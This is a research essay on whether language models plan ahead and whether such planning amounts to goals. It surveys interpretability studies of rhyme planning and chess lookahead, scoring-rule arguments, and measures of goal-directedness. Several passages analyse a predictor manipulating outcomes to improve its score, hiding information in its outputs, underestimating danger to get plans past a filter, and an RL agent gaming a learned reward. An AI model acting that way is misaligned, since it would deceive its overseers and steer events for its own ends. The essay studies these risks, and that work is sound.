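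One objection is that the feature for "accountant" might resemble the output for "an" and so promote it directly, without acting through other features. The researchers tested this by repeating the interventions with all the other features frozen, and the effects became much weaker. Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. But the researchers found the same pattern in "is 1 dog", which the model is less likely to treat that way. The evidence for planning here is good, but the plan covers only a couple of tokens.

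Couplets require more planning, and the results for them were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models generally began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the rhyming sound.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given how often they normally rhyme. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while still steering it towards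 the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the earlier words of the new line had not made it more likely.

The researchers found hints of planning over short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases such as "had a recurring dream" to accommodate the feature's word. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

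### Rhymes in other open models

Maar and colleagues used a cheaper method on 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's vectors over many first lines ending in each sound. They then took the difference and added it at a single token, multiplied by 1.5:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

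For most models, adding this vector at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 9B would normally follow "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with a line ending in "every trick", but adding the vector at the line break made it favour "sun and rain".

To measure backward planning, the researchers took the second line on its own, removed its last word and had each model fill it in. Every model chose words with the intended rhyme more often than chance. A shared topic could explain some of this, since a poem about a bird's wing is likely to mention singing. However, when the researchers kept the first line the same but steered the second towards a new rhyme, the second line led up to that rhyme nearly as well as ordinary lines lead up to theirs.

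The apparent conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results may come from differences between the two tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, and the push may have been strong enough to hide any help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line. The preparation they detected may also be brief. In a few examples from Gemma 2 9B, they traced it to two attention heads (units that copy information between positions), which made a real difference at only a few positions, usually towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that prepare the last few words of a line but not the whole line.

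Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among the models they tested, but that depends on how one interprets an intervention at the rhyming word. If changing the vectors at "brick" makes the model behave as though the line had ended in "rain", it will naturally rhyme with "rain". The model might use the information at "brick" only when it needs a rhyme, without having selected anything in advance. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared something, because the line break has no sound to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

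In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this directly with pairs of first lines that differ in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model continued from one line, they replaced its vectors at a single token with those from the other line. The table shows how often the model switched to the other line's rhyme when they replaced the vectors in every layer.

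| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In its earlier layers the rhyme depended on the rhyming word, and around layer 30 the information moved to the line break, mainly through five attention heads. The figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large to be noise.

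Probes alone would have given a different impression, because in the largest Qwen and Llama models, as well as in Gemma, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first words of the next line. But the Qwen and Llama models made almost no use of this information, which may have accumulated at the line break only because the line break attends to the word before it.

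The experiment measures only the final rhyme, so it tests forward planning but not whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. A model with no plan at the line break could still prepare a few words near the end of the line by using the first rhyme again.

### Lookahead in a chess network

The best evidence that a transformer can work out a sequence of steps comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They ran the network without the engine's external search, so it computed a move from the board in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that holds one vector for each of the 64 squares.

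The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, its vector for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the vector for one square from the changed position into the original.

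Doing this at the square where the player's second move lands, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also tried every other square except the one where they had changed the board and the one where the first move lands. The largest drop among these was 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an attention head that often carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the square of the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The evidence for look-ahead doesn't depend on the probe, because the interventions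 changed the network's choice of move.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and the lookahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and attributes the network's errors to learned priors that override the lookahead.

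This is closer to planning in the ordinary sense than anything in the rhyme experiments. But Leela's developers trained the network to match moves an earlier version found by searching, so its training rewarded good moves rather than accurate predictions of human play. The result shows what a transformer can learn to do within a few layers, but it isn't evidence that next-token training would teach the same thing.

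### What the plans are like

The features behind these plans don't seem to be specific to planning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "green" is active when the word appears in all sorts of text, even misspelled. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 likewise just represent the word. They become part of a plan when they are active before the word is due and other features use them to select what comes first. (Whether a plan of this kind amounts to a goal is a separate question.)

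The mechanisms that use these plans are specific to particular tasks. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for words like "accountant" in unrelated stories, the word often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". Swapping the planned noun in ten test sentences produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

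A model's plan can also be less specific than a word. Maar and colleagues tried to make two Gemma models end a line with "night" instead of the rhyming word "light". Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They were much more successful at changing the rhyming sound, so these models seem to plan a sound more readily than a particular word.

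Most of the plans are short. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is. The plan for the "rabbit" couplet is an exception, since it spans a whole line.

Planning becomes more common as models grow, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. Llama 3 70B makes almost no use of the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after easier ways of lowering the loss have run out, and start with the most common cases. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan, since the training text supplies "an" even if the model fails to predict it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own output, including any wrong article, which may increase that pressure.

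### Base models and newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had been further trained as assistants, so results from these models alone can't show that next-token training produces plans. Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base versions of Qwen-3 on two of the tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is" when a single animal remained. The researchers suggest that the "a" or "an" task resembles ordinary text, while the counting task benefits from the emphasis on mathematics in later training. They compared only the base models' answers and did not trace the features behind them.

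Maar and colleagues' interventions provide more direct evidence. Steering at the last word also changed the rhymes of base models, although it worked less well in two that already rhymed poorly. The effect at the line break appeared in both the base and the further-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Further training generally strengthened the signs of planning but was not necessary for them. Qwen-3 may have been trained partly with multi-token prediction, so these Gemma results are a cleaner test of what next-token training can do by itself.

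All of these models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small, fast model released in 2024, and the open models in the rhyme studies date from 2024 and 2025. Jung and colleagues examined newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but these have only about 30 billion weights, and the researchers turned off their written reasoning before answers. They used a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, only to label the stories. The strongest current models may plan further ahead than those tested, since planning grew with size in most of these experiments, but the published results don't show how much further. Tracing features as Hanna and Ameisen did requires a model's weights and a separate network trained to interpret them, and they note that few such networks exist for large open models.

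## The argument that lookahead serves only prediction

A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming has a plan, but the plan may serve nothing except predicting text well. The argument that all of a language model's lookahead is like this has four steps:

1. Training keeps a computation only if it lowers the next-token loss.
2. The loss compares the model's forecasts with text that people have already written.
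3. So training keeps lookahead only as a means to better forecasts.
4. So lookahead implies no aim beyond forecasting.

Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* supports the opening premise by comparing training with evolution. Every human faculty can be explained in some way by survival and reproduction, and next-token prediction likewise created the structures inside a language model. Taken literally, the premise is slightly too strong, because training also leaves by-products that are not useful where they appear, as it did in OthelloGPT.

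The premise about existing text comes from *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), which describes training on human text as consequence-blind. The text doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so training doesn't reward the model for choosing an output for its effects. janus also accepts the next step, using chess as an example.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the last step. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence what happens. A forecaster can work out the consequences of an action, including publishing its own forecast, without preferring any of them. They call a predictor disinterested if training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

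However, neither janus nor Bengio and colleagues apply the whole argument to today's language models. janus warns that a training goal of this kind can still produce a model with other aims. Bengio and colleagues propose a new kind of system, partly because they think training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives. Their predictor would estimate whether statements are true and treat most documents only as evidence that somebody made a claim.

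### Favouring the easier text

Suppose every training text is two tokens long. The first token is A in 70% of texts and B in 30%. After A, the next token is equally likely to be any of four options, but after B it is always the same. Texts that begin with B are much easier to predict, so a model might seem able to lower its loss by favouring B.

It is convenient to measure the penalties in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so that a token with a forecast probability of one half costs 1 bit. A model that gives honest probabilities pays, on average,

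$$\underbrace{0.7\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7}+0.3\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.3}}_{\text{first token: }0.88}+\underbrace{0.7\times 2+0.3\times 0}_{\text{second token: }1.40}\approx 2.28$$

Now suppose that the model swaps the probabilities in its first forecast, giving B 70%. The loss on the first token rises to 1.37 bits. The loss on the second stays at 1.40, because 70% of the texts still begin with A whatever the model predicts. The swap therefore raises the total loss by 0.49 bits, to 2.77, without making the second token any easier to predict.

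The result is very different if the model writes the text itself and the same penalty applies to what it wrote. After the swap, it would write B 70% of the time and would seldom encounter the hard second token.

| Forecast for the first token | Cost on existing text | Cost on text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | 2.28 bits | 2.28 bits |
| A 30%, B 70% | 2.77 bits | 1.48 bits |
| B 100% | unlimited | 0 bits |

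A model that always wrote A, followed by the same one of A's four options, would also have zero loss. Scoring a model on its own text therefore rewards any predictable output, regardless of content.

When a model predicts existing text, knowing that B leads to a token that is easy to predict can help only if it indicates how often writers choose B. The capture that follows the fork in the chess record is informative in this way, but a model gains nothing by predicting a fork just because it would make the rest of the game easier to predict.

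### Why honest forecasts do best on existing text

The A and B example is a case of a general result about scoring rules, which are ways of grading forecasts. If a forecaster reports probabilities $p$ and the true probabilities are $q$, the expected score under the logarithmic rule is

$$S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\log p_i$$

A rule is strictly proper if $S(q,q)>S(p,q)$ whenever $p$ differs from $q$, which means that only the honest report gets the best expected score. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that it is the negative of the loss used to train language models. The cost of misreporting is

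$$S(q,q)-S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For the swapped forecast, this comes to the same 0.49 bits. Under teacher forcing, the true probabilities at each position depend on the actual preceding text, which the model can't change. A forecast at one position therefore can't reduce the loss at a later one, and total loss is lowest when every forecast matches the true probabilities.

This argument is compatible with pre-caching, in which a network accepts a slightly worse forecast at one position to improve later ones. In a comment on janus's essay, Caspar Oesterheld uses a small model to show why. One part of the model processes an input and passes the result to two others. One of these predicts a first answer, and the other predicts a second answer after being given the true first answer. If the shared part has limited capacity, training may make it devote less computation to the first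 answer and more to the second. This affects how the model divides its computation, but gives it no incentive to output a first answer that would make the second easier to predict.

Training also doesn't reward hidden messages in the output. Suppose a model is given 10 and must output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The part that gives the second answer is too small to calculate 89 from scratch, but it could add 55 to the ninth number, 34. The first part could pass along the 34 by answering 55.0000000000034. But in training, the second part receives the true answer, 55, instead of the first part's output, so the extra digits don't help it and only make the first answer less accurate.

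The lack of any reward for useful output also limits a model's capability. *Goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, notes that a language model doesn't learn how best to reason within its own context. Feedback shaped the human thinking that the model imitates, but next-token training gives the model no such feedback on text it would write itself.

### When forecasts affect the outcome

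The guarantee of honesty depends on the forecast having no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, so a forecast of $p$ makes the true probability

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

A forecast is accurate if $f(p)=p$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is about 0.47 bits for the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.97 bits for 60%. But a forecast of about 97% has the lowest expected loss, 0.36 bits, and raises the true probability to about 94%. A forecaster that chose its forecast for the best expected score would overstate the danger and help to cause the run.

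A different scoring rule would not solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the report with the highest expected score is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with two outcomes.

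But a forecaster that influences outcomes steers them only if something selects its forecasts for the results they bring about. Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. It will drift to 90% if it starts above 60%, and to 10% if it starts below. Both forecasts are accurate, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, which treats the latest outcomes as fixed data at each step, also settles on accurate forecasts under suitable conditions.

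Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which this could happen even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its forecasts:

- The model has learned to search, and chooses between predictions by their expected score.
- Some other process selects models by results, such as competition between companies.
- A model trained only on historical data generalises badly when it is used somewhere it knows it can influence outcomes.
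- Developers build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

The premise about existing text is true of ordinary next-token training on human writing, though less so when the data include text from earlier models. It doesn't rule out any of these routes, because it describes what training rewards, and the model may do something else with what it has learned.

### Being selected for low loss and aiming at it

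The argument also infers a model's aims from a fact about its history, that training kept lookahead because it improved forecasts. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner criticised a similar inference, the common assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would want reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and is not, in general, what the trained agent tries to get.

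He imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing the rubbish in front of it while it works, so the reward strengthens routines such as grabbing any rubbish that comes into view. Later the robot may learn that the button produces reward. But training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no motive to press it.

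Turner also objects that selecting for one thing selects equally for whatever always accompanies it, such as the colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it did not produce animals that try to maximise it. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* similarly distinguishes the measure that shapes a system from the states the system pursues, but it considers evolution an unhelpful illustration. Humans are born with very few specific targets and learn most of them from feedback during their lives, so a person's own learning is a closer parallel to training a network.

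The scope of Turner's claim is also disputed. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer gwern disagreed with him and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner himself excludes AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition plans to maximise its reward. A next-token predictor is very different from AIXI. Training computes the loss only after the network makes its prediction, the network never receives the loss as an input, and after training there is usually no loss to compute.

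Turner later became somewhat less confident, because a language model has already learned about reward from its training text before any reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward. Something similar could happen with prediction loss, since human writing also describes how language models work. But I know of no mechanism by which next-token training would favour thinking about loss over just predicting the text.

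Alexander's essay describes one such structure, which researchers at Anthropic found when they studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a next-token task. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the helix. Training on next-token prediction produced this mechanism, but nothing in it refers to prediction or loss.

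If training for low loss doesn't make a model aim at low loss, there is less reason to fear that it will try to make the world more predictable, as a forecaster that cared about its score might. There is also less reason to be reassured that accurate forecasting is its only aim. The model may have no aims, or it may have some that happened to go along with accurate forecasts in training.

### Goals that the loss cannot detect

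Two models trained on the A and B texts could both have a loss of 2.28 bits on the training data. One always gives honest probabilities. The other does too, except that it favours B when it detects that its output will become part of the text. The loss is therefore no reason to prefer either model, so the argument also needs the premise that training tends to find the honest one when both fit equally well.

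Simplicity offers some support for that premise. The steering model needs everything the honest one has, plus a way to recognise its situation and a tendency to act on it. These additions may be small if the model can already recognise its situation for other reasons. janus reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, because the text drifts away from what people write. Matt Goldenberg was sceptical of this in the comments, while Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali reported the same experience with a large model. These are anecdotes, and noticing the difference would not by itself lead a model to steer.

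A goal can also come from the text a model predicts. janus argues that a consequence-blind model has no instrumental reason to seek power but could still seek it as a terminal value, for instance after training to predict agents who seek power. If the model predicts such an agent correctly, the actions it writes will be aimed at gaining power for the simulated character, not the model. This distinction may not reassure someone who lets the model act on that text.

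Bengio and colleagues respond with an argument from rarity. In their design, a filter withholds answers that the predictor itself rates as too likely to cause harm. To get a harmful plan past the filter, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way over many questions. They expect very few of the possible predictors to do this, even among those with the same loss. Their main result is

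$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is sound, but the harder task is showing that $C$ is small. Bengio and colleagues require that training not depend on what happens after a predictor is released, even when developers choose between saved versions of it. Any increase in the share of dangerous predictors would then have to come from an accidental correlation between danger and something that does affect training. Hubinger and colleagues worry about just this kind of correlation. If predicting people well favours networks that can search, and such networks are more likely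 to have goals of their own, training could make networks with such goals much more common without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether their gradients or other features available to training indicate which ones are dangerous.

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable system would seek resources or protect itself to be more accurate. They answer that training never rewards a predictor for gaining resources or for making events easier to forecast. The lack of reward doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, so they also need the argument from rarity. That argument does not transfer easily to an ordinary base model, which has no such filter and does not separate facts from what people say.

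### Whether means stay subordinate to ends

If a model has something like instrumental goals, and they all serve prediction, they might stay within that role or come to operate independently. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals have a kind of built-in restraint.

They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. The baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some is an instrumental goal. Breaking the eggs while rushing to the shop would defeat the purpose of going, so the goal of getting cocoa includes an unstated condition that the baker should not ruin anything else the cake needs.

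Suppose a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake because a customer ordered one. The chef doesn't know what the next customers will want, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or damage tools. Other chefs are working too, so the eggs should go back where they can find them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, so this chef has a reason to leave some for the others, while a chef who cared only about the cake might take them all.

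Wentworth and Lorell hope this could lead to a corrigible AI, roughly one that doesn't obstruct people who want to correct or redirect it. If most goals in the world depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoided interfering with those resources would avoid interfering with most people's goals. They also suggest giving the agent no terminal goal, so that even its highest goals are of the restrained, instrumental kind.

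Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the restraint in their examples extends only to things that serve the shared terminal goal. The chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. A common need for resources can also produce conflict as well as consideration, since two rival restaurants that need the same eggs have a reason to compete for them. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to future work to state the implicit conditions precisely enough to train them into a system.

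Another difficulty is that instrumental goals may not stay instrumental. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one person compared subgoals to employees whom a company hires to help with its work, some of whom become hard to dismiss and eventually influence what the company does. Another participant replied that many people never grow to love their jobs, so this change is far from universal. A third proposed a way to tell whether a goal is still instrumental. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes spinach will keep eating it.

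Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage a slight confusion of the two can do. Their example has three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward $M$. From the ordinary state, each attempt to reach the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which always leads back to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep moving, and its average reward per step is

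$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 0.97. The stepping stone gives a poor reward but has a high value, $V$, because it leads to the goal. Now suppose that the agent instead maximises a mixture of the true reward $r$ and this value:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

With these numbers, a $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay on the stepping stone forever, earning −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

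They identify two features of the environment that make this possible: the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and the agent can spend as much time as it likes in some valuable but unrewarding states. Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but the reward it had learned from human feedback gave credit for getting close, so it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

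Such mixtures arise easily when a system learns rewards from human choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards can't distinguish these two motives. If people judge single steps by where they lead, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

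Most of this does not carry over to next-token training. The loss scores the predictions directly, so no learned reward could give credit for an intermediate step. The model also cannot stay at any point in the text, because under teacher forcing the text advances regardless of what the model predicts. Both protections disappear if developers later train the model by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human choices, as they do with many chatbots.

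Marklund and colleagues note that evolution seems to have made food and play rewarding in themselves, although they contribute only indirectly to reproduction, because rewards along the way speed up learning. This could apply to a base model only through what the network learns internally. A network trained on chess records, for example, could learn to favour lines that win material, even when the player it is predicting would not see them. The loss would penalise this on ordinary games, because giving too much weight to winning makes predictions worse, as it did in Jacob and colleagues' search.

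Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant also resembles training in one respect. The loss adds up the penalties at all positions, much as the chefs' dishes all serve one business. A computation that takes up too much capacity makes other forecasts worse, and one that stores its result where later positions can't read it doesn't help them. Training therefore pushes lookahead to fit in with the rest of the network. But the chef holds back because the chef knows what the cake is for, and can abandon it if the customer leaves. A network's lookahead may not represent its purpose. If so, its restraint comes from the loss and might not hold in situations unlike those in training. Researchers can test this by checking whether a trained planner still goes after a key that has become useless.

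## Tests for calling a planner goal-directed

A planner that goes out of its way to collect a useless key seems to have the key as a goal, but it might also be acting out of habit or imitating someone who would collect it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for whether a system has a goal, and these can give different results for the same system. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a good case for comparing them, because it chose "rabbit" as a rhyme and then wrote a line leading up to it.

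### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. Another is to assume that it works as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if we assume it knows that it would then lose a rook and doesn't want to.

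Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs and desires. This test excludes a lectern. We could say that it wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay put, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

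The rhyming model passes this test to a modest degree. Someone who knows that it is aiming for "rabbit" can predict the last word and roughly what the line will be about, without tracing how one feature strengthens another. But the supposed desire explains only about eight words. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an AI agent whose many conversations over a day lead to a party. Little besides the goal of holding the party connects those conversations, so taking the intentional stance towards this agent helps predict a whole day's behaviour rather than a single line.

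### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal $U$ with some degree of competence, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. In simple settings, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

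Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $D$ is one of its decisions, $s_D$ is what it observes before deciding, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The term $\pi_\beta$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $U$ with competence $\beta$ would make the same choice. When $\beta$ is zero, this agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more often. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "maximum entropy" means that $\pi_\beta$ is as random as possible for its level of success.

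Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the formula measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

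The rhyme example can be set up the same way. Suppose the first line ends in either "grab it" or "brick", and the model can open the second line to suit "rabbit" or to suit "trick". The goal is a couplet that rhymes and makes sense. A model that chooses the suitable opening 80% of the time scores 0.19, like the mouse. A model that considers the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line scores zero for its choice of opening.

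This verdict holds only if the model writes the line itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Under teacher forcing, the training text supplies the rest of the line whatever the model predicts, so the same network with the same internal plan would score zero for the goal of completing the couplet. It could still score highly for the goal of predicting accurately, because its predictions affect its loss, but so could any good predictor, including one that doesn't represent its loss.

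The goal-directedness score can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system must score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. For example, if the way a model opens a couplet affects a reader's enjoyment only through the finished couplet, the model will score at least as high for the couplet as for the reader's enjoyment. This helps an observer who can't wait to see the long-term results of a system's behaviour, but it also means that a high score is no evidence of a terminal goal.

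### Using abilities for a given goal

A system that fails may be trying hard at something it can't do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Testing the model separately on each part of the task provides an estimate of $R_{\text{able}}$.

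In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of them did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. On another block-measuring task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. A prompt that urged the model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but performance still fell short of ability.

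For a couplet, the separate abilities could be finding rhymes and writing a sentence that leads up to a given word. Suppose random choices produced an acceptable second line 5% of the time, full use of both abilities would produce one 60% of the time, and the model produced one 38% of the time. Its score would be (38 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 0.6. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that their method assumes the model can work out how the parts of the task fit together. If it can't, a low score may reflect poor planning rather than weak goal-directedness. This is a serious problem for the couplet, since the model's ability to plan is itself in doubt.

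Their test also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Asking a chatbot for a couplet gives it a goal to measure its work against. But if a base model receives only the first line of a poem, nobody has given it a goal, and the test provides no way to determine what the model should be trying to do.

### Searching for an outcome

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser suggests testing a system's internal structure instead of its behaviour. To pass, the system must search internally for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. Good performance is not enough, because a player can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following simple rules without searching, as dxu notes in a dialogue with habryka.

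Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, but the experiment didn't show that the model compared the lines each word would lead to. The sound of the first line could have activated both features by association, and the stronger one could have determined the rhyme without the model scoring either word. The rhyme is therefore unproven as a case of search under this strict test, which requires such a comparison.

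dxu has a looser idea of what it takes to represent a goal. A system does so when it is easier to describe the outcome briefly than to list all the acceptable ways of getting there. A line that ends in "rabbit" is a short description, while the lines that fit it are far too numerous to list. The rhyme seems to qualify, and habryka guesses that language models have a huge number of goals in this sense, though only for outcomes relevant to the next token. dxu also counts a mixture of search and rules of thumb as goal-directed.

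### Why the tests disagree

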